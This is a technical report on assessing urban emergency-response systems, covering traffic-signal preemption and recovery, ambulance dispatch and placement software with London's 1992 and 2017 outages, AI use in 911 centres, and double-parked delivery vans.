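Some bus operators used preemption at first but largely abandoned it because it disrupted the signals so often. Buses on a route may send a request every few minutes, and a bus that misses one green is only slightly late. Many cities therefore want to give priority only to buses that are behind schedule. Heavy trucks may receive a longer green but not an earlier one, mainly to keep them from stopping at the front of the queue and pulling away slowly.

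Trains need preemption to clear vehicles off the tracks. Fire engines also have a strong case because they are large and cannot easily get around a queue. The National Academies say that ambulances and police cars typically have no preemption equipment because they can manoeuvre through traffic more easily, but Fairfax County and Plano include ambulances, and St Paul includes every police car. St Paul's police receive about 263,000 calls a year, ten times as many as its fire and ambulance crews, so including police cars can greatly increase the number of signal interruptions.

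### When two requests conflict

Each type of preemption has a rank in the controller's settings. Trains must rank above emergency vehicles. If two requests have equal rank, the earlier one takes precedence.

Suppose a fire engine on the main road sends its request three seconds after the controller accepted the ambulance's. The engine is also 35 seconds from the junction, so it would arrive 40 seconds into the sequence. Its crew sees a green light for the first nine seconds of the approach. The light then turns yellow and then red to let the ambulance through, and does not turn green again until second 48. A crew that assumed its request had secured the green would drive into the ambulance's path.

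In St Paul, a steady confirmation light beside the signal means that a crew will get the green, and a flashing light means that it must give way to another emergency vehicle. The city originally equipped only the two main approaches to each junction. In 1972, a police car and a fire engine had a fatal collision at an equipped junction, and the mayor then had every approach equipped. A vehicle on an unequipped approach cannot request priority, so the controller cannot rank it against the other vehicle.

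If a train approaches while the ambulance has a green light, the controller has to end that green and clear the tracks. With a minimum green of 2 seconds and 6 seconds of yellow and red, it could take 8 seconds to show green to the vehicles on the tracks. Engineers should include this case when they compare the signal's response time with the railway's warning time, a comparison nobody had made at Fox River Grove. Once the tracks are clear, the controller can serve movements that do not cross them, but an ambulance that needs to cross must wait for the train.

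An ambulance also takes priority over a bus whose request is already being served. If the controller is extending the main road's green for the bus when an ambulance requests a green from the side street, the controller ends the extension. Newer software can sometimes serve both vehicles by scheduling their requests. In an example from the National Academies, a truck passes on an extended green, and the controller then skips a phase to serve the emergency vehicle. Scheduling requires both vehicles to send their expected arrival times, but many detectors only close an electrical contact, which indicates that a vehicle is coming but not when it will arrive.

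Crews may also face a red light because a detector has failed or a pedestrian is still crossing. Even a correct green light does not guarantee that other drivers will stop. Plano recorded four crashes between emergency vehicles and other traffic at junctions in about 20 years of preemption. In three of them, the other driver ran a red light that the system had shown correctly.

### Does preemption prevent crashes and save time?

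The best-known crash figures come from a 1977 letter from St Paul's fire chief to a city councillor. The city had equipped 285 of its 308 signalled junctions for preemption by 1976. Emergency-vehicle crashes fell from eight in 1967 to an average of 3.3 a year later in the period, even though alarms and traffic increased. Eight was the highest annual figure, so crashes would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The numbers are also small, and the letter's published results don't compare St Paul with a similar city without preemption.

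These counts amount to a fall of 59%. A later fact sheet from the Federal Highway Administration gives the fall as 71%, citing the same letter. The higher figure may refer to crashes per emergency response, but the fact sheet does not explain it, and a safety case should not use it without the original data.

Plano's evidence is somewhat stronger. The city had seven emergency-vehicle crashes at signalled junctions from 1981 to 1983, or 2.3 a year, compared with 0.2 a year after it installed preemption, even though the number of signals grew from 46 to 194. Plano chose preemption because its crash rate was high, so the earlier period may have been unusually bad. Other things also changed over the two decades. Still, a fall of about 90% is hard to attribute to chance alone.

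Evidence on response times is also old. In a 90-day study in Denver, published in 1978, firefighters from three stations timed typical routes before and after the city installed preemption. Journeys took 14 to 23% less time, a saving of about 70 seconds on a route with three to six signals. Fairfax County's crews estimated that they saved 30 to 45 seconds at one congested junction. By contrast, the later fact sheet cites a 2023 presentation in which average delay per junction fell from 7 seconds to 1. The difference is plausible, since an average includes many junctions where crews would have lost little time without preemption.

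In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with every minute before defibrillation, according to American Heart Association figures cited by the Federal Highway Administration. Saving a minute may not justify interrupting the signals for a call that can wait.

### What other drivers lose

In the worked example, the main road loses its green at second 14 and regains it at second 48. Nearly 8 vehicles join its queue during those 34 seconds, at a demand of 800 vehicles an hour. The road can normally pass 22 vehicles in each cycle and 20 arrive, so it clears only 2 of the extra vehicles per cycle. If the recovery cycles keep the usual shares of green, the queue takes almost six minutes to return to normal. The combined delay is 24 minutes, spread across about 80 drivers.

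At 850 vehicles an hour, the extra queue would last about 16 minutes. This is consistent with Plano, where traffic near hospitals can take 10 to 20 minutes to recover after several calls at peak times. In Fairfax County, however, researchers found that side-street queues normally cleared in the first cycle after a preemption. Recovery time depends largely on the spare capacity of the approach that loses its green.

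*The Impacts of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on Urban Traffic Speed* (Teng, Kwigizile and colleagues, 2010) measured how preemption affected traffic in Las Vegas by matching signal logs with the GPS positions of vans that carry disabled and older passengers. Near a preemption, average speeds fell from 22.2 to 20.7 mph for vans travelling in the same direction as the emergency vehicle, and from 21.9 to 20.1 mph for vans on crossing streets. Vans travelling in the opposite direction did not slow down significantly, probably because they usually share the emergency vehicle's green. Speeds also varied more in all three directions, which the researchers consider a possible safety hazard.

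### How long a junction stays out of step

If a 40-second preemption, measured from the accepted request to the ambulance's departure, is followed by three 90-second recovery cycles, the junction is uncoordinated for 40 + 3 × 90 = 310 seconds. Six calls an hour, ten minutes apart, leave it uncoordinated for 31 minutes of that hour. Calls that arrive close together disrupt coordination for less total time. If a second vehicle's request is accepted 60 seconds after the first, it interrupts the recovery, which starts again after the second preemption. The two calls then leave the junction uncoordinated for 370 seconds instead of 620.

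Measured recovery times change the result considerably:

| Basis for the estimate | Uncoordinated time per call | Six calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example with three recovery cycles | 310 seconds | 31 minutes |
| Worked example with five recovery cycles | 490 seconds | 49 minutes |
| Las Vegas, average preemption and recovery | 223 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Las Vegas, average preemption and longest recovery | 568 seconds | 57 minutes |
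| Chantilly, Virginia, one recovery in a laboratory test | 363 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Route 7, Virginia, laboratory test with 210-second cycles | At least 14 minutes | The whole hour |

At real signals in Las Vegas in 2006, preemptions lasted 25 seconds on average, and recovery took 198 seconds. Some signals in the area had as many as 400 preemptions a week. If each preemption and recovery took that long, with no overlaps, such a junction would be uncoordinated for about 25 hours a week.

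The two Virginia tests used hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real signal controllers direct simulated traffic, so they reproduced the controllers' behaviour well. *Evaluation of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on the Route 7 Virginia Corridor* (Bullock, Morales and Sanderson, 1999) tested three junctions near a new hospital. The controllers usually took four or five cycles to regain coordination, but average travel time rose by only 1.6%. The junctions were far apart, so groups of vehicles spread out between them and preemption had less coordination to disrupt. When the researchers raised traffic well above its actual level, two preemptions increased travel time in one direction by 7.6%, but other cases showed no clear effect. The simulation could not reproduce drivers pulling over or an ambulance using the hard shoulder.

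In *Evaluation of Pre-Emption and Transition Strategies for Northern Virginia Smart Traffic Signal*, Park, Yun and Best (2008) found a larger effect at four junctions in Chantilly. One call from a side road raised average delay by 17% off-peak, from 65 to 76 seconds per vehicle, but only from 100 to 105 seconds at peak times. An assessor who tests only the rush hour could therefore underestimate the disruption.

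Recovery time by itself is therefore a poor measure of delay. A junction on an isolated road can take a quarter of an hour to return to its normal timing with little effect, while a shorter recovery can cause much more disruption where signals are closely spaced.

### Choosing how to leave a preemption

The recovery method is a setting in the controller, and a poor choice can prevent the junction from recovering. In the Chantilly tests, one method held the main road's green until coordination was restored, but in 39% of the 26-minute runs this had not happened by the end. A method that lengthened or shortened the cycles over two or three rounds restored coordination reliably. In the 363-second recovery in the table, the controller ran one cycle of 236 seconds and another of 91, instead of its normal 200 seconds.

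Another option is to keep the coordinated timetable running in the background during the preemption, so that the junction can rejoin it at the point its neighbours have reached. *Minimizing Negative Impacts Caused by Emergency Vehicle Preemption on Arterial Signal Coordination* (Xu, 2021) compared this method with four other exit strategies in hardware-in-the-loop tests of two junctions in Reno, Nevada. The background timetable produced the lowest overall delay, and leaving the exit phases unset performed worst. In the worked example, the background timetable would cut the uncoordinated time from 31 minutes an hour to 4. This method can still skip or shorten a phase whose turn passed during the preemption, so a side street may have to wait for another cycle.

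These results come from one model of controller on one road. Obenberger, in *Methodology to Assess Traffic Signal Transition Strategies Employed to Exit Preemption Control*, notes that little is known about which strategy works best. A city should therefore run the comparison with its own controllers and traffic. If calls are very frequent, the National Academies suggest considering whether to run the junction without coordination.

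### Preparing the whole route in advance

A detector with a fixed range starts preemption at the same distance in every situation, which may be too early on an empty road and too late behind a long queue. In *Strategy Analysis and Evaluation for Emergency Vehicle Preemption and Transit Signal Priority*, Guin, Roy and colleagues (2023) simulated a corridor in Georgia where the starting point changed with traffic. Their method aimed to minimise the emergency vehicle's delay while keeping each preemption as short as possible, and it outperformed fixed detectors. They also trained a machine-learning model to choose when to start preemption if less live traffic data was available.

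Central systems can prepare several junctions at once. Dispatch software identifies the vehicles on urgent calls, GPS tracks them, and the traffic control centre sends requests to the signals along the way. San Jose's system cost about $8 million less than equipping fewer junctions with roadside detectors, according to the Federal Highway Administration's fact sheet. But every preemption then depends on the dispatch software, the mobile network and the central traffic computer. If one of them fails, crews across the city could lose their green lights at the same time. The inventory should list these connections, and crews need to know immediately when the system is down.

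Predictive schemes estimate the vehicle's route and change signals before it comes near. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Results Suggested That the Knowledge of Detailed Trajectory Information Could Save* (2025) summarises a simulation of one such scheme on five maps. The share of red signals on a trip fell by 58 to 75%, and trips took 39 seconds less on average, but speed rose by only 1%. If both figures describe the same trips, those trips lasted more than an hour, much longer than a typical ambulance journey in a city. The simulation also added a fixed five seconds for each red light, regardless of queue length. The summary's estimate of about 3,000 lives saved a year in the United States is extrapolated from these time savings and is too speculative for a safety case.

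Reinforcement learning could in principle balance the ambulance's delay against other drivers' delays, but the designer has to choose how much weight each gets in the score. In the worked example, the main road's drivers lose 24 minutes in total. If preemption saves the ambulance 30 seconds, a controller that weights every vehicle's time equally would reject the request. It would accept only if the ambulance's time counted nearly 50 times as much. An assessor should ask for this weight and test the controller in heavier traffic, when other drivers lose more time in total but the weight stays the same. It is safer to make preemption a fixed rule that the learned controller cannot override, and let the software choose only when to start and how to recover.

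An emergency crew may also turn off the predicted route, and the signals ahead should then return to normal without waiting for the vehicle. Detroit's pilot, in which emergency vehicles contact signals before reaching them, could be used to measure how often crews leave the predicted route on real streets.

### What the city has to settle

The city and its emergency services first need to agree which vehicles may request preemption and for which calls. Restricting preemption to urgent calls is easier if the dispatch software activates the equipment, since a crew might otherwise leave it on. Neighbouring services may also need access for their vehicles, which St Paul allows under a formal agreement that requires those services to train their crews. Plano raised concerns about unauthorised use when devices for ordinary drivers went on sale, and coded requests can keep such users out.

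The ranking should cover every type of priority request at each junction, including those from trains and buses, and engineers should test each pair of request types in both orders of arrival. When two vehicles have equal rank, engineers should confirm that the crew refused priority sees a warning in time to stop.

Engineers should decide on the minimum pedestrian crossing times before they calculate the detection distance. If a crossing needs 20 seconds instead of the 12 in the worked example, the ambulance's green starts 8 seconds later. To make up those 8 seconds, the detector would have to pick up the ambulance about 110 metres further away. Where a bend or another junction makes this impossible, the crew should expect to stop.

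A cap limits how long one request can hold the signals. In the controller that Xu tested, the preemption ends immediately when the cap expires, even if the vehicle is still there. The ambulance in the example needs 40 seconds, so a 30-second cap would end the preemption before it got through. Without a cap, an ambulance parked near a junction with its transmitter on could hold the signals indefinitely. The longest preemption in the Las Vegas sample lasted 120 seconds, so a city could start with a similar cap and adjust it for its own queues.

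The logs should record who made each request, when the green appeared, when the vehicle cleared the junction and when coordination returned. A city can then replace the assumptions in the worked example with its own data. It can also use the logs to find false calls, which may come from a defective detector if the controller is set to keep each request until it has been served. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2006) warns that preemption is not a "plug and play" system and recommends a field test before a city installs it widely. That test should include a second emergency vehicle on a crossing approach, with both crews ready to stop.

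## Automating ambulance dispatch and placement

Green signals can shorten an ambulance's journey, but the journey's length depends first on which crew is sent and where that crew was waiting. Dispatch software can recommend both choices or, in some designs, make them with almost no human involvement. An assessor needs to know the software's assumptions about travel times and future calls, and what happens when its information is wrong.

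### Why the nearest crew can be the wrong one

An ambulance service makes two kinds of decision. When a call arrives, it chooses which crew to send or queues the call. When a crew becomes free, it sends the crew to a waiting call or chooses where the crew should wait for the next one.

The simplest rule for the first decision is to send the closest available crew. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes it as the most popular rule in research among those that ignore future calls. It needs only crew positions and travel times, but does not account for the gap in coverage that the crew leaves behind.

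Suppose a call is 5 minutes from crew A and 6 minutes from crew B. The next call will come before the dispatched crew returns, and it has an 80% chance of being in A's district and a 20% chance of being in B's. Either crew would take 3 minutes to reach a call in its own district and 12 minutes to reach one in the other's.

| Minutes | Send crew A | Send crew B |
|---|---|---|
| This call | 5 | 6 |
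| Next call, if in A's district (80%) | 12 | 3 |
| Next call, if in B's district (20%) | 3 | 12 |
| Expected time for the next call | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| **Expected total for both calls** | **15.2** | **10.8** |

Sending the nearer crew, A, saves one minute now but adds an average of 5.4 minutes later. But the better choice depends on the forecast. Sending A would be better if fewer than about 56% of next calls came from A's district, or if the chance of a second call before the crews return were below about 19%.

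A would also be the right choice if the first patient's extra minute counted more than 5.4 times as much as a minute for the next patient. Guigues and colleagues weight response time four times as heavily for high-priority calls as for low-priority ones. With that weight, software would still send B to an urgent call to save time on a less urgent one that hasn't happened yet. An older method, by Andersson and Värbrand, always sends the closest crew to the most urgent calls and considers future calls only when dispatching to the others. This gives up some average performance but is much easier to justify to the first patient's family.

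Software can use the same figures to decide where a crew should wait. If A and B are both busy and a third crew becomes free, its average response time to the next call would be 4.8 minutes if it waits in A's district and 10.2 minutes if it waits in B's. Software that minimises the average would place it in A's district, and anyone who calls from B's would wait 12 minutes. An assessor should therefore ask for response times by district as well as the average.

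### Coverage scores and demand forecasts

A real service has too many crews and districts for a table like this, so software often scores how well the free crews cover each zone. In the Andersson and Värbrand method, each free crew adds more to a zone's score the closer it is, and the software divides the total by the zone's expected demand. With equal weights for all crews, a zone that expects four calls and has crews 4 and 8 minutes away scores (1/4 + 1/8) ÷ 4 = 0.094. A zone that expects one call and has a single crew 10 minutes away scores 0.1, so the busy zone has slightly worse cover even though its crews are nearer. For a less urgent call, the software looks at the crews that can arrive within a set time and picks the one whose departure leaves the lowest zone score as high as possible.

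Guigues and colleagues replaced this score with a model that estimates how often calls would find no suitable ambulance at a station. In simulations with call records from Rio de Janeiro, they compared their method with nine others. It usually did best on their own measure, which combines urgency, response time and ambulance type, and its response times were among the shortest. Its advantage disappeared when ambulances were scarce, because the model treats stations as independent, while in a shortage crews often come from far away. No other method did consistently well in a shortage either. A supplier's results from a well-staffed service are therefore weak evidence of how its system will perform when ambulances are scarce.

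Each decision took milliseconds, but preparing the model for 16 ambulances took about four days of computing. A city should ask how quickly such software could adapt to a closed station or a new pattern of calls.

*Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) reports that a machine-learned policy beat closest-crew rules, especially in areas with few calls. The rules tended to draw ambulances towards busy areas, while the learned policy moved crews in anticipation of calls elsewhere.

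All these methods need a forecast of demand, which is difficult to make for small areas. *Predicting Ambulance Demand* (Zhou, 2016) points out that the number of calls from one square kilometre in one hour is almost always zero. US services commonly average the calls for the same hour and weekday over four consecutive weeks in each of the previous five years, according to *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch* (2020). A forecast for 6 to 7 p.m. on a Friday is therefore the average of 20 past counts, and a new housing estate will barely affect it for years. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* describes a newer approach that runs many simulations of the fleet 30 to 60 minutes ahead, so dispatchers see a range of possible situations instead of a single prediction.

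### London, October and November 1992

Until January 1992, staff at the London Ambulance Service wrote each emergency call on a paper form. A conveyor belt carried the forms across the control room, and an allocator chose a crew using notes about each vehicle. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's official *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found unanimous agreement that this system was inefficient and that computers should replace it.

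The service's managers wanted to automate almost everything in one step, which no other British emergency service had tried. Radio equipment would transmit each vehicle's position, and crews would press buttons to report their status. The call taker could accept the crew the software proposed if that crew was within 11 minutes of the patient. A specialist allocator would step in only when no crew was that close.

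The system was not ready in time, so from January 1992 staff took calls on the computer and gradually used more of its functions. They kept paper as a backup, and allocators corrected the software's mistakes. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room, merged three divisions into one operation for all of London and had staff use only the crews that the software proposed. The software had not changed in any relevant way in the preceding weeks, but staff were now less able to correct its mistakes.

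The design needed near-perfect information about where every crew was and what it was doing. But radio coverage had blackspots, the channels became overloaded at shift changes, and busy crews pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle. Until that month, an error in a formula had also caused the software to miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. As calls increased during the day, these small errors started to feed on one another:

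1. Wrong positions and missing status reports left the software with fewer crews to choose from.
2. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free.
3. Mismatches produced exception messages for staff to clear. Uncleared messages produced more messages, slowed the computer and scrolled off the screen.
4. Patients waited longer and people rang again to ask where the ambulance was. Average ringing times peaked at around 10 minutes.
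5. Frustrated crews may have pressed more buttons out of order or swapped vehicles more often, which would have made the software's information even worse.

At one point, staff deleted the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer. This probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

An invented example shows how suddenly such a loop can start. Suppose crews handle 60 jobs an hour and send four status reports per job, of which 5% fail. That produces 12 exception messages an hour, and staff can clear 15, so a test at this load would find no backlog. At 80 jobs an hour there are 16 messages, one more than staff can clear. If every uncleared message generates another in the next hour, the backlog grows from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31, and reaches 255 by the eighth hour.

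The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average October day, although managers blamed unusually high demand. Calls were only 6% above average after the inquiry adjusted for repeat calls. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had also told Parliament that excessive calls caused the difficulties, but she later said this was not strictly accurate (Hansard, 1993). According to the inquiry, the computer did not fail technically on those two days and largely did what its designers intended.

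On the afternoon of 27 October, the service returned to a partly manual method. Staff took calls on the computer, printed the details and chose the crews themselves after consulting the nearest station. With extra staff to answer the phones, this worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer slowed down and then locked up. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and the memory had run out. The backup computer did not take over because the supplier had set up the switchover only for the paperless version, and nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff went back to paper and voice messages for everything. Few people were calling at that hour, so the failure caused little disruption.

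Press reports suggested that the October breakdown might have caused 20 deaths, and *Safety failure* (Anderson, 1998) repeats that about 20 people are believed to have died. The inquiry found no support for this in the coroners' courts, and only these courts could decide whether a delay had caused a death. Coroners had not blamed the service in any of the 26 cases they had considered since November 1991. That period began almost a year before the breakdown and ended when the inquiry reported in early 1993, so the finding doesn't prove that the delays were harmless. A safety case can cite the long delays as established, but not the 20 deaths.

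### New Year's Day 2017

The London Ambulance Service's dispatch system failed again at half past midnight on 1 January 2017, the busiest night of the year. A software upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database from properly emptying its store of deleted items. Under heavy load, managing that store took up all the computer's capacity, according to the service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017).

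Staff used paper forms and cards for about six hours. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but entering the paper records and returning to normal took another four hours. The service usually receives 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly receives more than 2,500, and staff working on paper could not keep up. Neighbouring services were supposed to help but were busy with their own New Year calls, so the London service had calls redirected automatically. Other agencies answered 494 of them.

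One patient who died may have been treated late because of the number of calls and because staff were working manually. The patient was conscious when the call began, and the call handler stayed on the line. When the patient's condition suddenly worsened, the service raised the call's priority, and an ambulance arrived 12 minutes later. Because the inquest was still pending, the service's report gives no view on whether any delay affected the outcome. The reviews found no other significant effect on patients. The service had brought in extra clinicians for the night, who helped spot patients getting worse while they waited.

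Staff had trained on the paper system and knew when to switch to it, unlike in October 1992. The service had also practised with five planned shutdowns in 2014 and 2015. But NHS England found that the contingency plans were not robust enough for a failure at the busiest time of the year. In April 2017, staff worked on paper from overnight until 1:30 p.m. during planned maintenance, without measurable delays. A successful rehearsal at a quiet hour therefore does not show that the same fallback would work on New Year's Eve.

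### Traffic, hospitals and radio

Dispatch software needs travel times that reflect current traffic. In *Measuring spatiotemporal accessibility and equity of emergency medical services in Shanghai, China*, Zhu, Xu and Zhu (2025) used travel data from web maps to calculate that the city's average ambulance response time rises from 11.46 minutes in smooth traffic to 13.08 minutes at peak times. The share of residents an ambulance could reach within 12 minutes changed proportionally more, falling from 60.6% to 41.9%. The map data describe ordinary vehicles, so ambulances that can pass queues may be faster. *Urban Environmental Determinants and Spatiotemporal Patterns of Emergency Medical Service Response*, a study of recorded calls for injuries, also found the longest travel delays between 5 and 9 p.m., when traffic was heaviest.

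Route guidance can therefore make dispatch software choose the wrong crew. In the example with two crews, B is the better choice only if its trip exceeds the estimate by less than 4.4 minutes. In the earlier example with two navigation providers, the swings in traffic added five minutes to every journey. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) recommended that the London service work with the city's transport authority to obtain near-real-time traffic data. These data would improve the estimates, but the dispatch software would also need a safe default for when they stop or arrive late.

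Hospital queues leave fewer crews available for dispatch, because a crew has to stay until the emergency department takes over the patient. The ambulance service has little control over how long that takes. Suppose a service with 32 crews handles 20 calls an hour and each job takes an hour, including the handover. On average, 20 crews are busy and 12 are free. If handovers take 30 minutes longer and the call rate stays the same, an average of 30 crews are busy and 2 are free. Guigues and colleagues found their placement method unreliable in this kind of shortage. Dispatch software should therefore receive current handover times, and tests should include a day when several hospitals are full.

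Radio and mobile networks carry crews' positions, status reports and instructions. Before October 1992, nobody had calculated how much extra traffic London's new dispatch system would put on the radio network. On 26 October, the ambulance service told staff to keep voice messages to a minimum. More data messages then got through, but crews and controllers could no longer sort out wrong assignments by talking. A city that moves dispatch to data links should keep enough voice capacity for staff to correct assignments when many are wrong.

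### AI that answers or listens to emergency calls

US emergency call centres that use AI do so mostly in supporting roles. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of centres are using AI, piloting it or still only evaluating it. The 740 professionals surveyed wanted to use AI first for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

In San Diego County, an AI system answers the sheriff's non-emergency line, while people still answer every 911 call. In the first week, it diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers. On one day, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). A comparison of two days is weak evidence. The system is sensibly designed to send callers to the queue for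 a person if it cannot determine how to handle their call.

Milwaukee uses AI to train operators and to review recordings of every call, but does not use it during live calls, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) describes how Seattle's fire department analysed medical calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public. An assessor may therefore have to ask each service directly what AI it uses.

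New Orleans is evaluating a tool that would ask 911 callers whether they are reporting an incident the centre already knows about, and pass other calls to a person, according to ARY News' *New Orleans uses AI to help manage 911 emergency calls* (2026). Repeat calls helped to overwhelm London's ambulance service in 1992, so filtering them could be valuable. The danger is that the tool could treat a second crash near the first as a duplicate, so tests should include such pairs.

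Other software analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, including two randomised trials. In one of the trials, the software caught more cardiac arrests than usual dispatch did, but fewer than one in five of its alerts was correct. Dispatchers who received alerts were no faster, and they recognised 93.1% of arrests, compared with 90.5% without alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so many false alerts, dispatchers may have had little reason to trust a correct one.

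The other trial tested software that ranked less urgent patients when ambulances were short. Staff put patients in the right order 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it, but Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. Eleven of the other studies developed new models, but none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. A city that buys such a product should first run it on its own calls without acting on its output, and compare the results with what happened to the patients. The comparison should include callers who speak little of the local language, because language barriers were common in the cases missed by a cardiac arrest detector already in use.

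### When the records misstate demand

Placement software learns where calls come from, which is not always where emergencies happen. Suppose the 80% figure in the two-crew example comes from raw call counts, and several passers-by usually report each incident in A's busy district. If incidents are actually split evenly between the districts, sending A takes an expected 12.5 minutes over both calls and sending B takes 13.5. The software would still send B, because it would estimate a saving of more than four minutes.

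Incidents that nobody reports are harder to correct for because they leave no record. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes research that uses duplicate complaints to city governments to estimate how many incidents go unreported. In New York, richer neighbourhoods reported problems at higher rates. Those reports were not ambulance calls, and people may report heart attacks more consistently than fallen trees. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) estimated under-reporting from about 580,000 of Atlanta's 911 records and found less of it in well-developed areas. But the model assumes that neighbouring areas have similar reporting habits, and there is no count of unreported emergencies to check its estimates against.

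Past dispatch decisions can be biased too. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) warns that software trained on old call records learns from a human process in which researchers have documented racial and socioeconomic bias. Ambulance placement could reinforce such bias. If ambulances reach a district slowly, residents may start driving patients to hospital themselves, and the resulting fall in calls would seem to justify placing even fewer crews there. None of these studies measured this effect for ambulances, so an assessor should treat it as a hypothesis. Hospital records of patients who arrived by car or taxi would help test it.

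### Testing dispatch software before it goes live

A replay of a recorded busy day is a good first test. The London inquiry noted that automated tests could have included a realistic number of position errors and failed messages. The team can remove 5% and then 10% of status reports from the replay, add a third more calls and lengthen hospital handovers. The system is not ready if exception messages arrive faster than the planned number of staff can clear them.

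The same replay should compare the software's choices with the closest-crew rule, separately for each district and level of urgency. The system should then run for several weeks without a restart while engineers monitor its memory and storage, because both London crashes happened when capacity filled up unnoticed. A test of that length might not have caught the 2017 fault, which took 18 months to appear, so monitoring has to continue after launch. Staff should also rehearse dispatching on paper, with as many simulated calls as the service receives on its busiest night and no help from neighbouring services.

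## Fitting delivery vans, pavement robots and drones into shared space

A parcel van stopped in the traffic lane can delay an emergency crew even when dispatch software has sent the right one. Delivery operators plan their use of streets, pavements and low airspace mostly without telling the city. An assessor needs to know what their planning leaves out and how quickly somebody can clear an obstruction.

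### How delivery routing works

A routing program starts with a list of stops. Each has an address, an estimate of how long the handover takes and sometimes a time window, such as 9 to 11 a.m. The program uses predicted travel times between stops to look for the cheapest order that meets every window. A van with 15 stops could visit them in about 1.3 trillion different orders, so the program doesn't try them all. It typically builds one workable round, then swaps stops or moves them between vans as long as this lowers the cost.

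Routing programs largely ignore the time drivers spend looking for parking, according to *Modelling the performance of delivery vehicles across urban micro-regions* (2023). *Does Parking Matter?* (2021) found that including this time in route planning can make rounds significantly faster where parking is scarce. On the faster rounds, drivers park in fewer places and serve several customers on foot from each.

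Even these plans count only the carrier's own time, not the delay a stopped van causes everyone else. Double-parking saves the driver a walk and costs the carrier, at most, a fine. Streetsblog New York City's *Study* (2024) reports that companies like Amazon already budget for the tickets, according to Jordan Goldstein, who managed a Columbia University study of delivery trucks.

### What one double-parked van does

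Suppose a road has two lanes leading to a signal with a 90-second cycle and 44 seconds of green. The junction can pass 44 vehicles from this road in each cycle, and 30 arrive. A van then stops in one lane for 12 minutes, 20 metres before the stop line. Only 3 vehicles fit in front of it, so in each cycle the junction passes 22 vehicles from the open lane and 3 from the blocked one, and the queue grows by 5.

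By the time the van leaves, 40 extra vehicles are waiting. Together with the 15 that normally wait at a red light, they fill a 200-metre block, and one more cycle would block the junction behind. The queue takes about four more minutes to clear. Other drivers lose about 330 minutes in total.

A bus that joins the queue after nine minutes has 30 extra vehicles ahead of it and loses 108 seconds. Because it is now late, it requests ten more seconds of green at the next junction. If the side street there matches the one in the first worked example, 12 vehicles can leave it in that cycle instead of 17. Fifteen arrive, so three have to wait for another green, even though the van never entered that street. The signal log records a valid priority request but not the van that delayed the bus.

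If the van had stopped at least 56 metres from the stop line, eight vehicles would have fitted in front of it. The junction could then have passed all 30 vehicles, if drivers used the space. Keegan and Gonzales (2018), in *Evaluation of Urban Freight Deliveries Using Microsimulation and Surrogate Safety Measures*, modelled this effect in more detail. In one of their examples, a van anywhere within 125 metres of the signal overloaded the junction. With different green times, the junction stayed within its capacity even when the van was as close as 50 metres. But setting those times requires the van's position, and drivers don't report a stop that could get them fined.

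Keegan and Gonzales also had six hours of video from one block of 8th Avenue in New York, which showed 14 deliveries lasting 12.4 minutes on average. Unless some overlapped, a delivery was under way for almost half of the six hours. The Columbia study, commissioned by Open Plans, a group that campaigns on street policy, estimated that one double-parked truck delays 43 cars by more than two minutes each, or about 90 minutes in total. The worked example gives a larger figure because its van stops close to a busy signal.

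### Evidence from the kerb

Dalla Chiara and Goodchild (2020), in *Do Commercial Vehicles Cruise for Parking?*, analysed 2,900 delivery trips in central Seattle. They estimated that drivers spent 2.3 minutes per trip looking for a space, or 28% of the average trip. The search was shorter where the kerb had more loading zones or paid parking, and longer where it had more bus zones. Giving kerb space to buses may therefore put more circling vans in their way. Many drivers don't find a legal space. In a Seattle count reported in *The Final 50 Feet Urban Goods Delivery System*, 41% of commercial vehicles were in unauthorised places.

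The strongest test of a remedy is also from Seattle. *Providing curb availability information to delivery drivers reduces cruising for parking* (Dalla Chiara, Krutein and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 274 sensors in the loading zones of a ten-block area and 11 drivers hired to make mock deliveries. The drivers completed 33 routes, about half of them with an app that showed free spaces. The app cut the time spent searching for parking by an estimated 27.9%. The researchers had told drivers not to double-park, so the experiment could not show whether the app reduces double-parking.

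Booking worked poorly in Philadelphia, where drivers could reserve space in 21 loading zones between October 2022 and April 2023. *Smart Loading Zones to SMART Grant Funded Projects* (Malik, 2024), the city's evaluation, found that bookings covered only about 2% of the activity at these zones. At the five zones the city filmed, about 618 vehicles arrived each day and parking officers checked 11. Of the vehicles they checked, 89% had no right to be there. A driver with a booking could therefore easily find the space taken.

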